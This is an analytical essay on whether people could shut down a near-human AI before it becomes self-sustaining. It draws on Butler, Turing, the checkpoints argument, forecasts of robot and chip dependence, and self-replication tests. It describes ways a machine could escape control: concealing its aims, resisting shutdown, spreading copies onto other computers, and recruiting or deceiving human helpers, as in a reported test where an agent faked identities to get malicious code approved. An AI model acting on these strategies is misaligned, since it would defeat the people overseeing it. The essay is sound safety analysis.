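# Would societies shut down a near-human machine intelligence before it could sustain itself?

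## The argument, its history and its premises

People who worry about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence often picture a machine that permanently escapes human control. A common reply is that no machine would get that far. In its simplest form, the reply holds that a machine about as capable as a skilled person could not become a lasting danger, because it would still depend on people for electricity, chips and cooling. If it began to look dangerous, the argument goes, people would refuse to deal with it, damage it or switch it off well before it could manage without them.

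A near-human machine intelligence is an artificial agent about as capable as a skilled person at most mental work, while a superintelligence greatly exceeds people at almost all of it. A self-sustaining machine is AI together with the power plants, factories and robots it needs to keep running and growing without human labour. The period of dependence lasts from when a machine reaches near-human ability until it becomes self-sustaining. Suppression is anything people do to stop a machine gaining power. The worry is mainly about misaligned machines, which pursue goals their makers or users did not intend.

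### From Butler to Turing

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, recounts that Butler was a young Englishman who had read *The Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony. His letter applied Darwin's theory to watches and steam engines. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them more self-regulating power every day. He concluded that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race.

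Butler recognised that machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. Until they could reproduce by themselves, he wrote, they were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". He did not conclude that this would keep people in charge, but only that the machines would treat them kindly, much as people treat their horses, dogs and sheep. A farmer depends on his flock and still decides which animals go to market. If Butler's comparison holds, the stronger party's need for the weaker is a reason to keep the weaker alive and healthy, but not to obey it.

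At the end of the letter, Butler called for "war to the death" against machines of every sort and a return to humanity's primeval condition. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The letter is playful, but its point is a good one. Machines needed people in 1863, but people also needed machines, so a threat to destroy the machines would have been weak.

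Nine years later, in *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that had destroyed its machines. He recalled in a preface that the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, a learned professor persuades his countrymen that machines will supplant them. They destroy all machinery introduced in the previous 271 years, a числo reached "after a series of compromises", and outlaw further inventions. *The Book of Machines Chapter 8*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the professor's reasoning at length. He fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and he asks whether people ought not to check the movement "while we can still check it", even if that meant destroying machines that are harmless in themselves.

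That policy puts the argument from dependence into practice, and in Butler's Erewhon it leads to a civil war that lasts many years and reportedly halves the population. The anti-machinists fight with every known improvement in the art of war and invent several weapons of their own, apparently because they could not give up their machines while their opponents kept theirs.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots revolt even though they depend on a formula that humans control. As Taylor and Dorin tell the plot, robots do most of the work in a factory that makes robots, but nobody can make their "living material" without a secret formula that the founder wrote down and the factory keeps in a safe. When the rebelling robots surround the factory, the people inside realise that the formula is the only thing they have left to trade.

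In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) allowed that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned the idea only in passing and said that people would feel humbled even so. In another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he predicted "great opposition" to building such machines, some of it from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

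Turing thus had two main parts of the modern argument, that people could switch the machines off and that people would be hostile to them. He still told his audience to expect the machines to take control at some stage, citing *Erewhon*, because he thought that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". If he was right, the near-human stage will be short, and an argument that applies only to that stage will hold only briefly.

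### The argument as reassurance

Butler and Turing expressed unease, sincere or not, but later writers have used the same ideas to reassure readers. In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, published in Discover in 2011, Kyle Munkittrick replied to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had warned that advanced AI might alter the atmosphere or crowd out natural life. Munkittrick asked how it could do so without hands. He argued that Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, can start a nuclear war only because its makers launch it on the military network and link it to a fleet of armed robots. On a closed network, it would have been stuck there. He added that firing the missiles would also destroy the infrastructure that powers the machine.

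Munkittrick considered the objection that a clever machine might persuade someone to let it out. He called it "preposterous" to suppose that very smart scientists would be fooled by a program they had helped to write. Even if they were, he argued, the machine would gain little, because a few duped scientists could not give it an economy in which machines run every stage of production. He accepted that a rogue AI might wreck communications networks, but saw nothing else to fear from it until robots do all the labour.

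This reasoning conflates two claims, that an AI cannot act in the physical world and that it cannot do without people. The first is weak, since an agent that can send messages and pay invoices can get people to act for it. That objection does not defeat the second claim, because an AI that hires people still depends on them. The argument about suppression needs only the second claim.

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, added the suggestion that people would intervene. Presented with a scenario in which AI causes human extinction, he asked whether people wouldn't notice and "then go about turning these computers off". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark and adds that by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself. His concern was malicious use, however, and it is not clear that he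 had stopped believing people would turn the computers off.

The psychologist Steven Pinker placed the decision before the machine is built. He wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, always on and tamperproof, and his advice was "don't build one". The advice is sensible but hard to apply, because it leaves open who will refrain and what happens if somebody does not. Pinker has also offered something closer to a forecast. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reports in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* Pinker's view that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of the serious risks. Russell replied that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out what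 might fail. If Pinker's forecast led people to stop doing so, it would be less likely to come true.

The most developed version in this group comes from Blake Richards and three co-authors, who published it in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy, chips and the construction of data centres. It would presumably know this and try to preserve humanity, since people are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". To take over, it would need a fully automated economy, which they considered a long way off, and each milestone on the way would give people another chance to ask whether they want to continue. Richards and his co-authors accepted that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but only if it had access to the right infrastructure. They urged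 people to do everything possible to stop any government from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

The comparison with plants repeats Butler's comparison with livestock and has the same limit. People need plants and mostly preserve them, but they also fell forests and decide what grows where. Such dependence may well protect humanity, at least for a time, from a machine that would otherwise exterminate it. Whether people would stay in control is a separate question, and the answer has to depend on the milestones.

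### The checkpoints argument and its critics

Swoboda and colleagues turned remarks like these into an explicit argument, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. They were careful not to claim that any of the people they quote would endorse all of it. The reconstruction has three premises. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints. The checkpoints include:

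- the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all;
- the surrender of control over the resources it needs;
- the development of a fully automated economy;
- the granting of access to weapons of mass destruction;
- the possibility of shutting the system down once it poses a threat.

Finally, people can intervene at any checkpoint they reach. The conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these checkpoints.

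They think a checkpoint's chance of working depends on when it comes, and that those remaining once a superintelligence exists offer little hope. Such a system could make money on the financial markets, sway public opinion with fakes, and break into networks through software flaws that nobody else has found. It could also store copies of itself in many places, become so embedded in power grids and banks that removing it would do great damage, and threaten retaliation against anyone who tried. Russell calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and taken steps, and that people can no more turn it off than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

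Swoboda and colleagues saw more promise in the decision whether to build such a machine, but they doubted that people would make it well. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate so that nobody built it. Recognising the danger could be hard because AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, the tools for inspecting a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations, and commercial pressure rewards those who play the danger down. The paper's main evidence on cooperation is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked for a six-month pause in developing the most capable models. No leading laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the institute.) The episode is fair evidence that companies will not stop for a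 hypothetical danger while their competitors carry on, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they caught a particular machine doing something alarming.

This is a persuasive reply to people who expect to unplug a superintelligence, although it depends heavily on the definition. A system that plans and persuades far better than any human will presumably plan around a switch. But neither half of the verdict applies to the claim about near-human machines. That claim concerns a machine that is already running, so "don't build one" comes too late. The machine is also not a superintelligence, so the definition doesn't guarantee that it will outwit everybody.

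Some items in the reply apply to a human-level system more than others. Reliably beating the financial markets by superior analysis may well take superhuman ability, but human hackers find unknown software flaws. Storing copies in several data centres depends more on access than on exceptional intelligence. The damage from removing a system depends on how widely people have installed it, so turning off even a mediocre system can do a lot of damage.

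Russell's reply also applies only in part to a near-human machine. He holds that a machine doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off, because it will fail at its objective if somebody turns it off. That reasoning applies to a near-human agent as much as to a superintelligence. His confidence that the resistance will succeed does not extend to the near-human case, because a machine as intelligent as a capable person could have the motive and some of the means to resist and still fail.

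### Discrimination, sabotage, shutdown and confinement

Suppression can take several forms, and they call for different people to act at different times.

Discrimination means treating a machine worse than a person or company in the same position because it is a machine. A bank discriminates if it opens accounts for any adult with good references but turns away every AI agent, however well the agent has behaved. Thousands of people can discriminate without touching the hardware or consulting one another. If discrimination works, it does so by keeping the machine poor and short of allies.

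Sabotage is deliberate damage to a machine, or to the project or infrastructure behind it, by someone other than its operator. The usual example is the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms at the start of the industrial era. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, using the weavers to mock people afraid of new technology. In the present argument, such people are potential allies in shutting down a dangerous machine. Sabotage matters most when the machine's operator refuses to stop it.

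Shutdown means stopping a running system by software, by cutting its network or by cutting its power. A kill switch is a mechanism prepared in advance for fast emergency shutdown. In early 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues mention this case for other purposes. Shutdown was easier because Google controlled the system, the fault was embarrassing, and Google had little to lose by stopping one feature. All of these advantages might be missing when shutting down a dangerous near-human machine.

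Confinement, or "boxing", limits from the start what a system can reach or affect. Munkittrick's example is Skynet on a closed network, with no missiles and no robots. Of the four, only confinement has to be in place before there is any sign of trouble. Theorists have published formal results on how far anyone could guarantee it.

### The five premises

The claim that people would suppress a near-human machine in time can now be stated as an argument. For any such machine that is dangerous:

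1. (Dependence) For a time, the machine needs people for power, hardware, repair or something else that it cannot do without.
2. (Recognition) People see the danger within that time.
3. (Will) Those with power over the machine choose to act against it.
4. (Ability) They can reach the machine and stop it.
5. (No escape by foresight) The machine cannot defeat dependence, recognition, will or ability by anticipating them.

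Conclusion: people stop the machine before it can sustain itself.

The claim that societies would shut down a near-human machine intelligence before it could sustain itself is more demanding than the checkpoints argument, which concludes only that people have the ability to prevent a catastrophe. It also requires that they use that ability.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If Dependence is false because the machine has its own power stations and repair robots, it keeps running even when people withdraw everything they supply. Without Recognition, nobody sees a reason to act, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener objected as early as 1960 that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only when it is too late. Without Will, a company could see the danger and still keep the machine running for the revenue. Without Ability, everyone could agree that the machine must stop while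 copies of it run in a country whose government will not cooperate. Finally, a machine with enough foresight might behave impeccably until it no longer needed anybody, and the other premises would appear true until they failed.

Hostility could stop a dangerous machine without Recognition, that is, without anyone having understood the danger. The intellectuals in Turing's talk, for example, opposed thinking machines because they feared for their jobs. But this kind of hostility would stop a dangerous machine only if the machine were also unpopular, and it would not stop one that made the people around it rich.

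The premises also have to hold on a schedule. Let *T* be the length of the period of dependence, on which estimates differ widely. Let *r* be the time people take to recognise the danger, counted from the start of that period, *d* the further time they take to decide, and *s* the time they take to carry the decision out. Suppression comes in time only if

*r* + *d* + *s* < *T*.

A long period of dependence can make up for slow politics, and a prepared kill switch can make up for late recognition by shrinking *s*. The argument needs a separate premise about foresight because a machine could change each of these terms in its own favor. It could lengthen *r* by concealing its aims, *d* by making itself useful to powerful people, and *s* by spreading copies of itself, and it could shorten *T* by helping to build automated factories. It could do all of these at once, and a person of ordinary cunning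 could think of them all.

Because the premises work together, moderate confidence in each gives rather little confidence in the whole. Write the chance that suppression succeeds as a product, in which each premise has its probability given that the earlier ones hold:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4).

If every factor is 90%, the product is about 59%. If every factor is 80%, it is about 33%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, one would need about 99% for each factor. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much certainty a remark like Schmidt's requires. The product is the chance that suppression works against one dangerous machine. It differs from the chance that humanity comes through safely, because a near-human machine might have harmless goals, or might be dangerous but fail anyway. The claim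 that no such machine could become a lasting danger covers all of them, including any built after the first is unplugged.

### Prediction and advice

Much of the history above mixes predictions about what societies would do with advice about what they should be ready to do. Schmidt was predicting. Pinker's "don't build one" is advice, while his trust in the culture of safety is a prediction. Butler gave the most extreme form of the advice and immediately predicted that nobody would take it.

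The prediction and the advice must be judged on different evidence. The laboratories' response to the pause letter counts against the prediction, at least for dangers that are still hypothetical, but it does not show that a pause would have been a bad idea. The advice can also be sound when the chance of success is too low to support the prediction. Someone who puts the chance of successful suppression at one in three has no reason to feel reassured, but may have excellent reason to pay for kill switches and rehearse their use if that would raise the chance to one in two at a tolerable cost.

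If officials and engineers are confident that people would switch off a dangerous machine, they have little reason to spend money on making sure that people can. Belief in the prediction then makes it less likely to come true.

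## How long a thinking machine would depend on people

The Dependence premise is true of every AI system running today, since people operate the power stations, replace whatever breaks and make the chips. For the argument to hold, the dependence must also last long enough for people to act on it, and the people the machine relies on must be people who might refuse to help.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test in early 2026 for when AI would no longer depend on people. She defines AI as self-sufficient if, after every human died suddenly, the AIs, with their chips, factories and robots, could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

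This is a high bar. Machines that could keep themselves running for forty years but couldn't build a new chip would fail, though the difference might not matter to anyone trying to get rid of them. Whether an AI passes also depends on what people have built, not only on the AI's abilities. An AI that could run a power station through robots still fails if human crews run all the power stations. But Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production, and she would be surprised if regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks delayed them by more than a couple of years.

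### What would fail first

If people stopped work tomorrow, the machine's various supplies would fail at very different speeds.

Without people, a thinking machine would lose its electricity early. Jeffrey Heninger, in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post for the research group AI Impacts ("TAI" is transformative AI), points out that people run the plants that power AI. The grid also has many parts that can break, and people have to make and fit the replacements. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run unattended. Informal guesses range from two weeks to a few months, and even these may be too long for plants that need regular fuel deliveries. Backup generators would keep a data centre running longer, but they also need fuel.

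Cooling could fail even sooner. A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to carry away. If they stopped while the power stayed on, the servers would have to slow down or shut off within minutes. The cooling equipment runs on its own, but people clean filters, treat water and replace worn pumps, so an unattended data centre would run until the first breakdown that its spare equipment could not cover. How long that takes must vary a good deal between buildings.

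There is no single deadline for repairs in general. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, discusses many of the jobs involved. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, mentioned the technicians who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. A data centre with spare servers can keep running after some fail, so without repairs a machine would probably lose capacity for a while before it stopped working.

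Chips last much longer. Heninger puts the life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. If the chips in a fleet had an average life of six years and their ages were evenly spread, the fleet would lose about a sixth of them each year. In a fast-growing industry most chips are young, so losses would start more slowly. A machine could also adapt to fewer chips, because more efficient code would fit more copies of it onto the same hardware.

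Heninger describes the supply chain behind the chips as one of the most complicated ever created. Each step has only a few key players, in different parts of the world. Much of their knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the factories.

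Chip factories also depend on mining and transport. People have to dig and move the high-purity quartz that becomes silicon wafers. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, Lee says, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the equipment cannot. Yet if all the mines and chip factories closed, a machine with power and cooling would run as before until its existing chips and any stockpiled ones wore out.

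So the supplies that are hardest for a machine to replace are also the slowest to run out. A machine with its own solar farms and repair robots but no chip factory would still be dependent by Cotra's test, perhaps for decades. But if people refused to sell it chips, the refusal would take five years or more to work, and the machine could spend those years looking for another source. Unless people used force, the machine's dependence would stop being useful for suppressing it once it had secured its power and repairs, which may happen long before it can make a chip.

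Heninger was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger replied that a machine that caused this under present conditions would probably doom itself. It might be able to rebuild the supply chain alone, but it could not be confident of that without practising first. He argued that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice one lying about its aims. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people would see conventional robot factories going up and attack them before the AI could finish.

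A reader complained that Heninger had not considered the problem from the AI's point of view and so had missed some obvious partial solutions. The complaint is fair, but Heninger's main point still holds. A machine with long-term plans has good reason not to kill people it cannot replace, though that would not keep them in charge, as with Butler's livestock.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Both forecasts are the judgements of well-informed people rather than the results of a formal model, and the gap between them suggests that very little is known about the timing.

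They disagree mostly about robots. Lee does not think the humanoid robots now on sale come anywhere near humans at handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand applies with the help of a great many touch sensors. The moderator, Clara Collier, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody yet has the sensors to collect the data a robot would need to learn human dexterity. She also gave the usual reply that robots can make up for a weak sense with a different one, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar.

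Cotra suspects that software holds robots back more than hardware does. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and if she is right, better software could make bodies like these useful. But she is not certain, and wants to know whether somebody could build a great robotic hand for $100 million but wouldn't profit from it, or whether nobody knows how to build one.

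Lee's case about reliability is stronger. A human body, given food and rest, works for decades in all sorts of conditions. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee learned to be cautious about this from his own mistake. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no great breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take. Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to go from a humanoid prototype that can do what a person can to 100 million or a billion affordable,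 repairable robots.

Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots as good as human bodies existed and production doubled every year. If 10,000 robots were built in the first year, output doubled each year and no robot ever broke, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. On this path, Cotra's ten years would be enough only if about ten million robots were sufficient or production more than doubled each year, and only if the robot bodies were good enough at the start.

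If each robot worked for only a week before returning to the factory, keeping 100 million of them at work would mean building or rebuilding about five billion a year. Lee's point is that nobody would pay for that. He accepts that growth becomes predictable once it has started, but a robot that breaks down every week would not sell well enough to start it.

He also expects most of the money to go to simpler machines. For most tasks, a machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid and can do nearly all of the work, as long as a person brings it parts and repairs it. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest. If so, robots could transform industry and still leave AI dependent on people, because a production chain stops if nobody does the last 1%. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remainder. She says programmers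 automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but coding, conversation and essay writing all arrived together when companies trained models on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

She had two replies to Lee's example of the vanished chip workers and their unwritten knowledge. The first was that companies will train AI on what those workers know, because automating their jobs is profitable. The second was that an AI with enough general ability could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. The second reply is more important because it would also cover jobs that nobody had thought to automate in advance. But trial and error in a chip factory takes time and ruins expensive material, and a machine that had lost its human helpers might have little time or material to spare.

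Collier, Lee and Cotra also disagreed about how much investment this automation will attract. Collier suggested that a chip factory that ran itself would be worth far more than a robot that delivers lunch. Lee was not sure. He assumed that most routine work in these factories is already automatic, and that replacing the workers would save only their wages if they are not what limits output. Cotra answered that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, and that the pressure to build more factories will be intense. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but thought that the limit might be the expertise of Taiwanese engineers, which again raises the problem of unwritten knowledge. The financial incentive to automate is also weaker further up the supply chain, among the thousands of suppliers that make components.

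Lee has the stronger argument about robots, since he can point to machines that worked and then took years to spread. But Cotra says her forecast also assumes big increases in the general intelligence of AI, and she allows for a second route in which superintelligent systems design tiny self-replicating machines, partly biological, and skip the robot industry altogether. A machine that stayed near human level could not count on that kind of help, so its period of dependence might well be closer to Lee's estimate. If it became much more intelligent, the period could be short, but the people trying to stop it would soon no longer be dealing with a near-human machine.

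Both forecasts run from 2026, but the period of dependence, *T*, starts when a near-human machine arrives. If one arrived five years from now, Cotra's forecast implies that people would more likely than not have less than five years to recognise the danger, decide and act. Lee's median implies forty-five years. People also might not know when the period of dependence had ended. Cotra expects an ambiguous stage in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody can say how irreplaceable those people are.

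### A list of hurdles and a way round it

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to be more systematic in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024). He listed 21 technologies that AI would need in order to survive without people. They include self-repair, a supply of spare parts, sustainable energy, the ability to find and process raw materials, and control over the machine's physical surroundings, which is the closest item to cooling. The most ambitious is self-replication, by which he means making new hardware and installing working software on it. He then collected ratings of how hard each technology would be to achieve with full human support, with remote support and with none. He concluded that AI would probably need more than a century to become fully independent without human help, and that with full support it might take several decades.

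These numbers are very weak evidence because they came from chatbots. Yamakawa drew up the list with ChatGPT's help, then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each item. In four of the five rounds, everything was rated harder with less human help. The fifth round, with Gemini, reversed the order and rated independence easiest for an AI alone in space. The agreement among the other four doesn't add much support, since the models learned from much of the same text. Some of the items are also odd, such as judging by human ethical standards, which was rated among the hardest although it is not obvious why a machine would need to do that to stay alive. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much.

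The list is still useful because it shows how many separate things have to work. Yamakawa also writes that as long as AI cannot sustain itself, people can use their physical abilities as a bargaining chip, and they might deliberately delay its independence to keep that advantage.

All of these estimates assume that a machine has to replace something like present-day industry. Some people who worry about AI reject this assumption. They imagine that everyone has died and left behind one AI, as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge parts to build more robots, and each additional chip and solar panel they find runs another AI of the same ability. The failure of the grid doesn't affect the AI, which runs on solar power. With a little ingenuity, a good electrical engineer could run a chip from a solar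 panel and some car batteries, so presumably this AI could too.

The story assumes a lot, including robot hands good enough for the work and a single chip that can run a genius-level mind. If those assumptions hold, it seems right that a small group of machines could run for years on what people left behind and slowly rebuild the industries they needed. This is a good answer to Heninger, who thought that killing everyone would be close to suicide for a machine. It is a much weaker answer to someone who expects living people to shut the machine down, because the robots in the story do so well thanks to full warehouses and the absence of anyone to stop them. With people still around, the machine would have to buy or steal every panel, and two robots in a shed would not last long if hostile people found them.

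### Needing people and needing one's opponents

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of people involved and track how the number changes. If she is right, a machine could depend completely on people but need only a small fraction of humanity, since forty million people, for example, would be about half of one percent.

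The number of people a machine needs could also fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra describes a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand people do unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces so that the AI, which supplies all the expertise, can direct them. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would not put up with it. He thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, because there are too many jobs in too many places. The figure matters because, as Cotra says, a machine that needed only thousands or hundreds of people could get by with a small group who had joined it willingly or whom it had coerced.

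Heninger considered the objection that a machine might enslave or persuade the people whose skills it needs. He accepted that it might, but thought winning over all of them, across the world, would be much harder than winning over a chosen few. It seems unnecessary to win them all over, however, because a machine with money, or with a company or government behind it, can buy what it needs in the same markets as everyone else. A miner in Chile could help supply it with copper just by going to work, and would probably never learn which data centre the copper ended up in.

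When the machine does need somebody's personal agreement, it can ask or lie. *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an AI agent invented several online identities to win a real person's approval for malicious code. It failed because a human reviewer spotted the code and refused. That refusal is encouraging, but a machine looking for helpers can be refused many times and still succeed if one person agrees.

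A machine might also serve people who have strong reasons to keep it running. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that governs a country through human puppets while it builds robots, and notes that an AI could even rule the world without robots if it enslaved people. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work.

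The Dependence premise therefore supports the argument only if the machine depends on people who would refuse to supply it. Opponents can stop a machine by cutting off something it needs, provided they control every supplier it could reach and its supply would run out soon enough. They can't stop it this way if it can find one willing supplier for each of its needs.

Chips come closest to meeting the condition about suppliers, because so few firms can make the best ones that a handful of governments could in principle agree to cut a machine off. But chips last for years, so the machine could keep running on the ones it already had. A machine would fail very quickly without electricity, but a great many companies sell it, and a machine that lost one supplier could try another. Only the operator of the building where the machine runs could shut it down immediately without anyone else's cooperation.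 The argument therefore depends heavily on the operator, who may have the most to lose by switching the machine off. It also assumes that the machine runs only in that building.

### Software on other people's computers

A program can escape its operator's control without becoming self-sustaining. If it ran on rented or stolen computers, it would still need power stations and chip factories. But people would keep those running for their own reasons, and the program would rely on their work.

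Several groups have tested how close AI models are to being able to copy themselves and keep the copies running. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that AISI introduced in 2025, covers the separate abilities this would require. The five leading models tested did not pose a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. They had trouble passing the identity checks that businesses run on their customers and setting up copies that would last.

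According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But the tests took place in simplified, controlled environments, and AISI does not claim that a model which can do each part of self-replication could complete the whole process. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute also judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to obtain computers and keep access to them. The institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate of its own accord.

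In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, went further and tested the whole process by telling models to break into other computers and start a working copy there. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report, gives the results. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, small enough to run on a single high-end chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen did so in 19%. In one run the smaller model spread to four computers in four countries in under three hours, after a single instruction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded most often, in 81% of attempts, but Palisade had it install Qwen instead of itself because Claude's files are not public.

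Palisade had planted security weaknesses in the computers for the models to find. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist not involved in the study, comparing such environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also said the models are so large that the AI would have to send 100 gigabytes across the company's network each time it took over another computer, which would be easy to notice.

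Smaller models would make less. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of size) could carry out the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security. The company projected that small models would do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It also said that no fully autonomous replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

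Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who calls the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the possibility is worth considering but warns against reading it as a prediction, since nobody knows how likely it is. Her caution seems right, because the work extrapolates from simplified tests. That is a reason to secure the devices, but a rather poor basis for naming a date.

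Another worry is that copies might change and improve as they spread, as living things do. Hintze (2026) tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models* and found that very small language models can replicate and evolve. This is harder for capable models. An AI can easily copy its own files, but exact copies do not evolve. It could instead teach a new model from scratch, but the new model would lose much of its parent's ability. When Hintze tried this with one of the smallest real language models, the offspring took about two days to produce on a powerful chip and had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on a set of standard tests. He concludes that for a large model this route is, for now, technically and economically infeasible. He also thinks the size of current models would make it easy to detect one spreading in secret, though better hardware and algorithms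 may change that.

At present, a machine cannot be both close to human ability and inconspicuous. The most capable models are large and need specialised chips, while a model small enough to run on a television falls far short of a skilled person at most mental work. This trade-off is likely to ease because small models keep improving.

If a near-human machine spread in this way, *T* would stay the same but *s* would get longer, because people would have to find out whose power the machine was using before they could cut it off.

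## Whether confinement could keep it dependent

A machine that cannot reach the outside world cannot buy solar panels, hire people or commission factories, so confinement would lengthen the period of dependence, *T*. It would also shorten *s*, the time a shutdown takes, because everyone would know which building the machine was in and no copies would be running elsewhere. Both effects would help the argument for suppression. But confinement would be difficult to maintain, because anyone who builds an expensive machine will want to use what it produces.

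### Chalmers on leaks

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof singularity". "Singularity" is a common name for runaway growth in machine intelligence. A blogger's report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (the drug that gets people out of the simulation in *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slowly. People would watch the simulation, but the machines inside could not see how people reacted.

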